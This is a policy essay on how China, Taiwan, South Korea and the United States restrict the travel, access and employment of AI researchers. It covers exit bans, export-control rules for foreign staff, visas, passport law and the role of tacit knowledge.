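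In June, Ball complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. This is the main argument that a clear rule would be fairer. Ball wrongly predicted that officials would refuse every request until they had a standard. They cleared both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within weeks, before the framework was ready. Those approvals strengthen the complaint, because a company that wins approval without a standard can't know whether the next decision will be the same.

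A published standard would let small companies prepare as well as large ones can, and make it easier to see when officials treated two similar models differently. But it would not be enough to prevent abuse. Chinese officials turned registration into licensing despite written rules, and American officials could do the same under a vague statute. Developers would therefore need criteria limited to what a model can do, and a court able to enforce them quickly.

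## Permission to leave the country

Everything known about China's requirement that some AI staff get permission before each trip abroad comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. China's law on exit bans is public, but the government has published no list, criteria or application form for the permission requirement.

### From advice to permission

On 28 February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) reports that officials worried that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States would detain executives as bargaining chips. The fear of detention had a precedent in 2018, when Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the Chinese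 technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States (Asia Business Daily, *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*). Anyone who did travel had to report afterwards on the people they had met. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* reports that the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, and that there was no official ban.

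Stricter measures followed over the next 19 months.

| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Advice to avoid the United States | Unnamed sources, Wall Street Journal |
| March 2026 | Exit bans on two founders of Manus | Unnamed sources, Financial Times |
| May 2026 (date of report) | Permission required of selected staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek | Unnamed sources, Bloomberg |
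| 15 September 2026 | New border rules take effect | Published text |
| 28 September 2026 (date of report) | Permission required of some spouses and children | Unnamed sources, Bloomberg |

These measures may not all be part of one plan. Bloomberg's sources said the permission requirement was not necessarily linked to the Manus case, and Bloomberg treats the September border rules as separate from it.

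### How the permission requirement works

Officials decide who needs permission to leave by judging each person's importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer, according to The Straits Times. An engineer with rare knowledge could therefore need permission when a more senior manager does not. The people chosen so far include founders, researchers and executives. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that government departments notify those chosen and plan to add more names over time.

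The reports do not describe what a traveller has to submit when applying for permission, how long officials take to answer, or whether anyone can appeal. They also do not name the body that decides, referring only to "relevant authorities" or to Beijing. Bloomberg asked the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology for comment and got no reply, but the request does not establish that the ministry makes the decisions.

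One way to enforce such a requirement is to keep people's passports. Chinese state-owned companies already do this with senior executives. In March 2025 The Information reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key employees, especially those in research and development, so that they could not leave the country without approval. The Decoder cautioned that nobody had confirmed whether DeepSeek's management or the government had imposed the limits, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees they affected.

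A government can also stop people at the border, which requires a formal decision. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explain that an employer's refusal to approve a trip does not by itself create an exit ban. Border officers enforce a ban when a competent authority has imposed it and notified the immigration administration. They can stop a traveller even if the employer has approved the trip.

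Under a 2019 notice to courts in Shandong province, the body that decides to ban someone from leaving the country fills in a form with the person's identity number and attaches the legal documents behind the decision. A ban normally lasts up to three months. The limit is six months for people with unresolved civil cases or unpaid taxes, and a year for suspects in serious national-security crimes. These limits apply to each request, so a ban can last longer if the authority renews it.

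No published rule sets a penalty for a person on the AI list who travels without permission. Song and Guan describe a public official's failure to get approval as generally an internal administrative matter. A private company could presumably discipline or dismiss an employee for it. Evading a formal ban is more serious, because anyone detained for crossing the border illegally can face a further ban of six months to three years.

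Border officers cannot stop someone who is already abroad and refuses to return, but that person still depends on Chinese officials to renew a passport. China's Passport Law allows officials to refuse a passport on national-security grounds. Under the September rules, a citizen who commits offences abroad that endanger national security can also face an exit ban of six months to three years after returning to China. The reporting on AI staff describes no case of officials using these powers against a researcher who stayed abroad.

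The authorities can also influence researchers through their relatives. Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need permission even for short trips abroad, though Bloomberg's sources did not know whether this applies to every listed person's family. The sources gave no reason for the change. It probably prevents families from moving abroad ahead of the researcher.

Bloomberg reports that China has long placed similar travel limits on the families of nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives at state-owned firms. Applying them to the families of people at private companies seems to be new. However, Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, said he knew of no earlier case of such limits being extended to relatives, according to HK01's *中美AI競賽｜人才「保衛戰」燒向家人？*.

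### What the September rules allow

The new border rules are State Council Order No. 841. China's cabinet approved them on 29 June 2026 and published them on 31 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Most of the 19 articles cover matters that have little to do with AI, such as false visa applications and agencies that help people travel. The important provision for researchers is the last part of Article 4, which Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives in Chinese and English.

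Under this clause, the commerce ministry or another central government department may bar a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person has violated rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters and this may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The department therefore does not have to prove that harm occurred. Other bans under Article 4 last between six months and three years, but the technology clause sets no time limit.

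The clause does not require anyone to seek permission before a trip. Song and Guan say that a person's occupation or employer alone cannot justify a ban under it, and Article 4 does not mention relatives. The permission requirement must therefore have another legal basis. Japan's Center for Information on Security Trade Control interpreted the clause as covering threats to national security even when no particular rule is breached, but the text requires a breach.

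An older and broader law, the National People's Congress' *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), has been in force since July 2013. Its Article 12(5), quoted in Han Kun (2026), lets central government departments stop a citizen from leaving if the departure may endanger "national security or interests". The citizen need not have done anything wrong. Officials could use this power to enforce the AI list at the border, though they have not publicly said that they do.

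Article 6 of the new rules requires the department that imposes an exit ban to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and the possible remedies. But the department may withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Officials could probably use that exception in many technology cases. Article 6 also does not require the notice to come before the ban takes effect, though Song and Guan say it must. A person could therefore first learn of a ban at the airport. *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15* (Hamamoto, 2026) also raises this possibility.

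The Cyberspace Administration of China said the rules target illegal cross-border activity and would not affect ordinary travellers with legitimate reasons to go abroad, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that officials could define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily, The New Indian Express reported. Chong said outsiders would learn how broadly the rules apply only from actual cases. By 6 November, Hamamoto had found no cases under the technology clause and no detailed instructions for applying it.

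The clause could become more important if China adopts its draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. An engineer who then took a controlled training method abroad without a licence would commit the kind of violation the clause requires. A longer list of controlled technologies would allow officials to lawfully keep more researchers in the country.

### The Manus founders

The best-known exit bans in the AI industry began six months before the new rules took effect. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, and Meta announced in December that it was buying the company for about $2 billion.

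In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign-investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, although both lived in Singapore. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* summarises this account from the Financial Times. No charges had been brought at the time. Mint's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country*, a Reuters story, says the two men could still travel within China, but notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

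China's foreign ministry said it had no information about the bans (Caixin Global, *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban*, 2026). However, the Wall Street Journal also reported them, and Fortune (2026) notes that Beijing routinely stops people from leaving the country when they may face an investigation.

On 27 April the Chinese authorities ordered the companies to undo the sale. The travel bans stayed in place. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* cites an August report in the Financial Times that Beijing planned to lift them once Manus had separated from Meta. By 28 September Xiao was back in Singapore for a product launch. In October a source told Lianhe Zaobao that the restrictions on both men had ended (*Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*).

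The timing suggests the bans did more than keep two witnesses available. Regulators had decided by 27 April, but the founders apparently stayed in China for months while investors arranged to buy the company back. Officials may still have needed the founders' help to carry out the order. But if the Financial Times was right about the plan, the founders' freedom to travel depended on completing the buyback.

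### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan has a published rule requiring approval for travel to only one destination, mainland China. A 2022 amendment to its law on relations with the mainland covers people who work on "national core key technologies" with government commissions, subsidies or investment above a set level. They need permission to enter the mainland during this work and for three years after it ends. A committee led by the interior ministry, with members from the security and justice authorities, reviews each application. Anyone who goes without permission faces a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million, roughly US$60,000 to US$300,000.

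The same researchers can visit Japan or the United States without permission under this rule, unless other secrecy rules apply to them. The rule also applies only to publicly funded work, so an engineer on a purely private project does not need permission, however valuable the work. Taiwan published its first list of core technologies in December 2023. The 22 entries covered defence, space, agriculture, chips and information security, including methods for making chips at 14 nanometres or smaller.

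South Korea relies mainly on employment contracts and criminal law. Companies and institutes that hold a "national core technology" must make agreements on confidentiality and job changes with the specialists who handle it. A separate law for strategic industries, in force since 2022, lets a company designate key specialists and agree with them on limits to joining foreign competitors. A company that seriously fears a leak can ask the government for records of a specialist's trips in and out of the country. Neither law requires specialists to get permission for ordinary travel.

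| | China's AI list | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Individuals whom officials consider strategically important, and some relatives | People in government-funded work on core technologies | Specialists who handle national core technologies |
| Main requirement | Permission before each trip abroad | Permission to enter mainland China | Agreements on secrecy and changes of job |
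| After the work ends | Unknown | Three more years | Whatever the agreement provides |
| Main penalty | None published | Fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million | At least three years in prison for leaking the technology abroad |

South Korea punishes people for leaking technology, whether or not they travel. Since July 2025, the court can add a fine of up to 6.5 billion won, more than US$4 million. Leaking a technology covered by the strategic-industries law carries at least five years in prison. The justice minister can also stop a person under criminal investigation from leaving the country, whereas China does not seem to require an investigation before putting someone on its AI list.

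### The right to leave in international law

Under Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty from 1966, everyone is free to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict this right only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. The restriction must also be consistent with the other rights in the treaty.

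The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, explained these conditions in its General Comment No. 27 of 1999. The law must set precise criteria and not give officials unlimited discretion. A restriction must be able to achieve its purpose, be the least intrusive way of doing so, and be proportionate to the interest it protects. The right to leave covers short trips as well as emigration.

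The Covenant has bound South Korea since 1990 and the United States since 1992, though the US Senate declared that people could not rely on it directly in American courts. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, so its only duty is not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Hong Kong and Macao apply it under separate arrangements. Taiwan cannot join because the UN does not recognise it as a state, but its legislature gave the Covenant the force of domestic law in 2009. A Chinese researcher therefore cannot hold the government to Article 12 as a South Korean researcher can, but the article still provides a standard for judging both countries' rules.

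A state that refuses to let an AI researcher attend a conference abroad could legitimately aim to protect military secrets. The Covenant does not list protecting a company's commercial lead as a legitimate aim, so the state would have to link that lead to national security. The Committee has said that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. Officials would need evidence about this person and this trip, and would have to consider milder measures, such as requiring the researcher to leave work devices at home. A refusal based on an unpublished list without known criteria would probably fail before a court reached those questions, because people could not tell from the law whether it applied to them.

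In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights considered a travel ban meant to protect secrets. Russia had refused a passport to a former employee of a rocket-design company who wanted to visit his sick father in Germany. The court, applying a similar right in a different treaty, ruled against Russia, partly because he could have passed on secrets without going abroad.

That reasoning is weaker for tacit knowledge. An engineer can email a document, but may have to work beside a foreign team for months to teach it how to run a difficult training project. A state therefore has a better case for restricting jobs with foreign competitors than for stopping holidays abroad. South Korea's agreements on job changes target this risk, while the Chinese requirement reportedly covers any trip abroad.

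The case for restricting a spouse is even weaker. A spouse who has never worked on AI has no technical secrets to reveal, so the restriction mainly serves to make the researcher come home. A government could argue that a foreign state might pressure relatives abroad, but it would need evidence of that danger in each case. The Covenant also protects family life. China has kept a spouse in the country in at least one case outside AI. Human Rights in China reported in August 2026 that the wife of the imprisoned artist Gao Zhen was barred from leaving on grounds of "national security".

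A temporary restriction is easier to justify, particularly during an investigation. In *González del Río v. Peru* (1992), the Human Rights Committee accepted that pending court proceedings can justify stopping someone from leaving. But delays in the proceedings had made the restriction last seven years, and the Committee found it violated Article 12. By this standard, China had a reasonable argument for briefly keeping the Manus founders in the country in March, since they lived abroad and might not have returned for questioning. The argument weakened after the April decision, unless officials could explain why the founders had to be in China while others completed the sale.

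Taiwan's rule comes closer to meeting the Covenant's conditions because it is public and limited to one destination and a fixed period. Its committee would still have to give good reasons for each refusal. For instance, it would have to judge a request to attend a parent's funeral on the mainland differently from a request to visit a chip factory there.

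## How the United States can restrict researchers

The United States does not require AI researchers to get permission before they travel abroad. The press does not seem to have reported any proposal for such a rule between September and early December 2026, though an obscure bill could have gone unreported. Officials can, however, restrict which foreigners work with a technology, what Americans do for foreign companies, and who enters the country. People who accept a security clearance also take on obligations concerning their travel. The government can cancel a citizen's passport, but the courts and Congress have limited the grounds for doing so.

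### Foreign staff and controlled technology

The deemed export rule treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague as exporting it. The rule defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, which an engineer can release in conversation or by letting the colleague inspect equipment. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, the rule exists because nothing discloses know-how more effectively than working side by side. The rule does not regulate hiring, and it exempts published information and research intended for open publication. This exemption covers much university work but little of what frontier developers keep secret.

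Permanent residents ("green card" holders), refugees and people with asylum count as Americans for this purpose. For other foreigners, the most recent citizenship or permanent residence determines which country's rules apply. An Indian citizen who later became a permanent resident of the United Kingdom counts as British. The separate rules on military technology are stricter. They count every citizenship a person has ever held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, so a British citizen who used to be Chinese counts as both.

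An employer needs a licence to share technology with a foreign employee only if exporting it to the employee's country would require one. Each application covers one person. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) lists what the employer should submit: the person's passport, visa and work permit, a letter describing the job, a plan for keeping the technology from other foreign staff, and a résumé that includes research and military service and explains any gaps. The bureau's policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts its conditions, which include a yearly report on the person's job and immigration status. The employer no longer needs a licence once the person gets a green card.

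The bureau has nine days for an initial review, and other agencies then have 30 days to give their views. The bureau must normally decide within 90 days or refer the case to the president, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. The average in 2025 was 62 days, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*, though that figure covers all export licences. The employer must keep the person away from the controlled work while the application is pending.

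For AI companies, the main uncertainty is which technology is controlled. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, but Mayer Brown wrote in June 2026 that the administration's policy was not to enforce it. The difference could matter because officials can revive an unenforced rule faster than they can write a new one.

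Some of a model's answers may be controlled even if the model itself is not. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* gives the example of testing a model's chemical or biological weapons skills, which could reveal controlled information to whoever runs the test. If the information falls under the military rules, officials' policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. The article therefore suggests keeping some employees out of such tests while otherwise letting them work with the model.

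When the US government tightened controls on advanced chips in October 2022, it let American companies share the related technology with Chinese nationals inside the United States without a licence, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) warned that this exemption could create a significant risk of unauthorised technology transfers.

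### The June order and a team of 100

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was much broader than the ordinary rule, because it cut off access for Canadian employees as well as Chinese ones. The controls ended after 18 days, much less time than an average licence application takes, so negotiating was more useful than applying for a licence for each employee.

According to Just Security, The Information reported that officials had already suggested an even broader restriction, which would bar foreign employees at US laboratories from frontier models. Objections from industry reportedly kept the idea out of the June executive order.

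Laboratories do not publish the nationalities of their staff, so this example uses an invented team of 100 to show how much a rule's wording matters. Suppose that, under the ordinary rule, the team's training code needs a licence for China and India but not for Britain or Canada. The second rule copies the June order and covers the team's newest model. The third would allow only American citizens to use that model.

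| Status | People | Ordinary rule | Rule like the June order | Citizens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens | 48 | Keep access | Keep access | Keep access |
| Permanent residents | 20 | Keep access | Keep access | Lose access |
| Refugees and people with asylum | 2 | Keep access | Keep access | Lose access |
| Visa holders who count as Chinese | 12 | Need a licence | Need a licence | Lose access |
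| Visa holders who count as Indian | 7 | Need a licence | Need a licence | Lose access |
| Visa holders who count as British or Canadian | 11 | Keep access | Need a licence | Lose access |
| Total affected | | 19 | 30 | 52 |

How much an order like June's would disrupt the work depends on what those people do. Suppose 6 of the 100 handle the model's weights, and 3 of them are visa holders. If further training requires 4 people on call, it would stop the day the order arrived, because only 3 would be left. Suppose another 10 people test the model for dangerous abilities, and 4 of them are visa holders. The remaining 6 would need 20 days to complete a round of tests that previously took 12, so the order would delay safety work as well as product development.

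The other 84 people write code and design experiments with the model's help, and 23 of them are on visas. Those 23 could go back to an older model, but the laboratory would also have to check its shared software, because an employee can use a restricted model without opening it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the restriction can extend to internal tools and agents that automatically pass an employee's requests to the model. If an agent built on the new model reviews everyone's code, the laboratory would have to stop it from reviewing code by those 23 people.

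The order would have a firmer legal basis for the 3 foreign employees who handle weights than for the other 27, who only send questions to the model.

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect customers' citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The change could allow the company to keep serving Americans under a similar order. But it might be worse for foreign staff, because a company that kept most of its revenue would be under less pressure to settle quickly.

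Immigration status is also a poor guide to who will leak. In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He is a Saudi citizen and a permanent resident of the United States, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*, so the deemed export rule would not have restricted his access. If the allegation is true, monitoring employees' conduct would have been more useful than checking their immigration status.

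### Americans who work for foreign developers

Export law can also restrict what Americans do abroad. Since October 2022, "US persons" have needed a licence to support the production of certain advanced chips in China. These include citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live, as well as American companies. The rule covers, for example, plants that make logic chips with the transistor designs used at 16 or 14 nanometres and below. Support includes servicing equipment and arranging deliveries, even if nothing involved comes from the United States. Within days, the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Commerce Department later exempted most people working for companies based in the United States or allied countries, so the rule now mainly affects those who work for Chinese firms.

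The rule leaves everyone free to travel. An American engineer may fly to Shanghai and give a public lecture, but needs a licence to help certain listed types of factory improve their output. The same restriction applies to a Chinese citizen with a green card, who can escape it by giving up the card, while an American would have to renounce citizenship.

The United States already has a narrow control on helping to train AI models. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that US persons may need a licence if they know that their work will help train a model for a company from China or certain other countries, and that the model is meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A broader rule could require a licence to help any developer based in those countries train a frontier model, whatever its purpose. It would presumably cover running and debugging the training, designing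 the methods and preparing the data. It would need to exempt published papers and ordinary teaching, partly because restricting them would raise serious free-speech problems.

Such a rule would be harder to apply than the one for chips. A chip plant is a building with known equipment, whereas a developer can train a model in several rented data centres, and an engineer working on one part may not know the total computing used. A threshold of 10^26 operations would also have missed every released Chinese model, if estimates of the computing used to train them are right. The department could instead name particular developers, which would be clearer for employees but would need constant updating. The department might also need a new statute, since its present power over Americans' activities is tied to weapons and to foreign military, security and intelligence services.

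A rule restricting work for foreign developers would still let researchers travel for holidays and conferences, but officials would struggle to detect someone advising a Chinese company by video call from home.

### Visas

The government can also bar researchers from entering the country. A May 2020 proclamation by President Trump suspends the entry of Chinese graduate students and researchers with past or present links to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy of using civilian science for military purposes. President Biden kept the proclamation in force. It does not apply to undergraduates. Officials have not published a list of the institutions, so applicants often cannot tell in advance whether an earlier degree disqualifies them.

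Companies hire many foreign engineers on H-1B visas, which are for specialised jobs. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on certain new H-1B petitions, and in 2026 he extended it to 21 September 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. An employer bringing 30 engineers from abroad would pay $3 million, which a frontier developer can afford far more easily than a start-up or a university can. Guidance from October 2025 exempted employers from paying for students already in the country who changed to H-1B status, so the payment mainly discouraged recruitment from overseas.

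The State Department has also told H-1B applicants and their families to make their social media profiles public for review. This can discourage people who already live in the United States from traveling abroad. An engineer whose visa has expired may still be able to work lawfully, but usually needs a new visa to return from a trip abroad. The engineer is allowed to leave, but could lose their job if a consulate delays or refuses the visa.

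Student visas may become shorter. Lawfare criticises a proposal to end "duration of status", which lets most foreign students stay for as long as their studies take. The version published in 2025 would have limited stays to four years. Many doctorates take longer, so a student could have to apply for an extension in the middle of a research project.

In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Companies list many risks that never materialise, and the filing is not evidence that officials planned any such action. But the government approved 219 H-1B beneficiaries for Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, so such actions could do the company considerable harm.

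Some people who worry about AI's dangers also want tighter limits. Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger safeguards on AI, included visa restrictions in its October platform, according to *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026). The following month its chair, Amy Kremer, called foreign nationals' access to sensitive information at AI companies a national security threat, but she did not propose stopping Americans from going abroad.

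### Travel duties that come with a clearance

The closest American equivalent to exit permission applies to people who have agreed to it. Under a directive in force since 2017, federal employees with access to classified information must send their agency an itinerary before a private trip abroad and normally need its approval. The directive covers intelligence officers and nuclear weapons scientists, among others. Employees must also report certain foreign contacts, and contractors have similar duties to report their trips.

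An employee with a security clearance who travels abroad without the agency's approval can face discipline or lose the clearance, which often means losing the job. But border officers do not check for this approval, and employees who resign no longer need it. Their secrecy duties continue after they leave. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer surrender the profits from his book because he had broken his agreement to let the agency review it before publication, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

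AI laboratories could copy much of this in employment contracts. A laboratory might require people who can copy a model's weights to report trips and any approach from a foreign government, and to leave their work devices at home when they travel. It could remove the access of anyone who refused, but it would have no power to stop them from travelling. California, where most leading developers are based, also voids most agreements not to join a competitor, so a laboratory there could not copy the limits on changing jobs that South Korea allows.

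Just Security recommends deciding access by a person's contacts and conduct more than by nationality. Its model is a military export rule based on whether someone regularly travels to certain countries or has continuing business there. Most employees would need only a basic check. People who use unreleased models or run dangerous tests would face a closer review, and the few who could move weights or disable safeguards would face the closest.

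The middle category may be far too large. If all of a laboratory's engineers write code with an unreleased model, as many at Anthropic did in 2026, nearly everyone would qualify for the closer review. In the team of 100, the category would cover all 94 people who do not handle weights. A laboratory could reduce that number by limiting and recording most staff's requests to the internal model and reserving the closer review for people who use it without safeguards.

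California law gives employees a right to see certain background reports that outside investigators prepare about them. Counterintelligence specialists say this discourages companies from checking for foreign influence. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers AI companies government help with vetting, and Just Security suggests that officials could keep the sensitive evidence and send the laboratory only a recommendation. That would protect sources, but an employee could lose access because of a mistake that neither they nor the employer could see. Federal workers who lose a clearance generally receive written reasons and can appeal, and laboratory staff should have at least the same protections.

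### Passports and people who have broken no law

Federal law generally requires American citizens to carry a valid passport when they leave the country, so cancelling a passport can work as an exit ban. The Supreme Court has decided four main cases on when the government may do this.

The State Department refused a passport to the artist Rockwell Kent, whom it accused of Communist sympathies. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled for Kent by five votes to four. It held that the right to travel is part of the liberty that the Fifth Amendment protects, and that Congress had not authorised officials to refuse passports because of people's beliefs or associations. It did not decide whether Congress could give them that power.

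In 1950, Congress made it a crime for members of registered Communist organisations to apply for or use a passport. The Supreme Court struck that law down in *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964). The ban applied whether or not members were active or knew the organisation's aims, and regardless of where they were going or why. The justices thought Congress could have protected national security with a narrower law.

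A year later, in *Zemel v. Rusk*, the Court upheld the State Department's refusal to let an American use his passport to visit Cuba. The department had closed Cuba to nearly all citizens for foreign policy reasons and had not singled him out for his opinions. In 1978, however, Congress limited such restrictions to countries at war with the United States, places with armed hostilities, and places where travellers' health or safety is in imminent danger. The government has used the last ground to restrict travel to North Korea since 2017.

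*Haig v. Agee* (1981) is the most helpful case for the government. Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, was travelling abroad to expose the agency's officers and sources. The State Department revoked his passport under a regulation on activities likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy. The Supreme Court upheld the revocation by seven votes to two, although no court had convicted Agee of a crime. It also held that officials could revoke the passport without a prior hearing, provided they gave him their reasons and a prompt hearing afterwards.

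Suppose an American engineer who knows an unpublished training method wants to attend a conference in Beijing. The engineer has broken no law and has no security clearance. Officials could not refuse a passport because of the engineer's occupation alone unless a statute clearly allowed it, and *Aptheker* suggests that a statute covering every frontier researcher and every foreign trip would be too broad. Under the 1978 limits, they could not close China to all Americans unless conditions there became dangerous. They could rely on *Agee* only if they had evidence that this engineer was likely to do serious damage abroad, such as messages offering the method to a Chinese military laboratory. With evidence that strong, prosecutors might be able to bring charges instead.

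A narrower statute would have a better chance in court. It might require permission to travel only for people who have recently handled the most sensitive model weights, and only for a limited time and for named destinations. It might also require the government to give reasons for a refusal and hold a quick hearing. Taiwan has a similar rule for government-funded researchers. Congress already denies passports to people who owe more than $2,500 in child support, and has authorised the State Department to deny them for large tax debts, so a criminal conviction is not always necessary. A court would still ask why a restriction on sharing the technology was not enough.

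Foreign researchers have less protection. A federal immigration regulation lets officials stop a foreigner from leaving if an enemy or potential enemy could use the person's scientific or technical training against American defences. The person can ask for a hearing. The government used powers of this kind against Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology who lost his clearance in 1950 and then tried to return to China. Officials kept him in the United States for five years without convicting him of anything. There is no public sign that the government has used the regulation against an AI researcher, but its wording is broad enough to cover one.

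## What mobility controls do to talent and secrecy

Restricting researchers' movement can protect only knowledge that they carry with them and that a rival cannot easily get another way. This is mainly tacit knowledge, meaning skills learned through practice that papers and files do not contain.

### What nuclear weapons show about tacit knowledge

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, social scientists at the University of Edinburgh, studied how much such skill matters in building an atomic bomb. Their paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), draws on interviews with American bomb designers and the history of national weapons programmes.

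Physicists understood the basic idea of the bomb by early 1943. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, had thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems of the design. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. Much of the extra work was practical, such as learning to mould explosives without cracks or bubbles and to set off every part of the charge at almost the same instant.

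By the late 1980s, nuclear weapon designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to simulate an explosion, but they still relied on judgement about when to trust the results. They said a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and failed. The United States had only about 50 good designers.

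The early history of nuclear weapons offers some evidence that documents can't fully replace experienced people. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original, although part of that time went into producing plutonium rather than making up for missing skill. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to Los Alamos's documents, and its first two tests, in 1953, both failed, though its designers had deliberately tried something different.

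Some evidence points the other way. Foreign programmes generally succeeded at their first test, which is hard to explain if skill is both essential and very difficult to re-create. Britain's copy took longer than the original project even though Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos. MacKenzie also notes that the American designers were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress their own judgement. These cases fit Dennis's conclusion in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often, cost more and take longer, but will not stop.

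For AI the delay is probably shorter, because a developer can run many small experiments in a week and soon learn whether a method works. Very large training runs are harder to practise, since each is expensive and few people have managed one. But the best Chinese models trail the best public American models by only months, and missing skill can explain only part of that lag because Chinese developers also have fewer advanced chips.

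### The channels that stay open

Keeping a researcher at home closes one channel between developers and leaves at least five others.

| Channel | What a rival can get | Effect of a travel control |
|---|---|---|
| A move to a rival | Methods and tacit knowledge | Blocks it while the person stays in the country |
| Published papers | Methods the developer chose to describe | None |
| Open weights | The finished model | None |
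| Remote work | Advice, and some tacit knowledge | None without monitoring |
| Theft | Code, documents or unpublished weights | Little, because files can travel alone |
| Copying from a model's outputs | Some of the model's abilities | None |

A travel ban would not have stopped the Google engineer Linwei Ding from uploading confidential files to a personal account. A US jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets. Competitors can also copy a model's capabilities by collecting its outputs, which doesn't require an insider. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

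A travel control helps more when fewer channels can carry the secret. Suppose a training method could leak through any of six channels, each with an independent 20% chance over a year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%, and stopping researchers from moving reduces it only to 67%. If a skill can pass only through a move or remote work, the chance is 36%, and the same control reduces it to 20%. A travel control therefore protects tacit knowledge more than it protects a method that fits in a document.

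### Where frontier researchers train and work

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on that question. Its initial sample was 675 authors who had papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere.

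An average of this kind can obscure one person's importance. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. If the United States had lost only Yang, the retention rate would have been 99%, but China would still have gained the founder of one of its leading developers.

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 whose history they could establish, 171 were at Chinese institutions and 15 at American ones. Only 24% had ever had American ties, and 63% of those had spent just one year in the United States.

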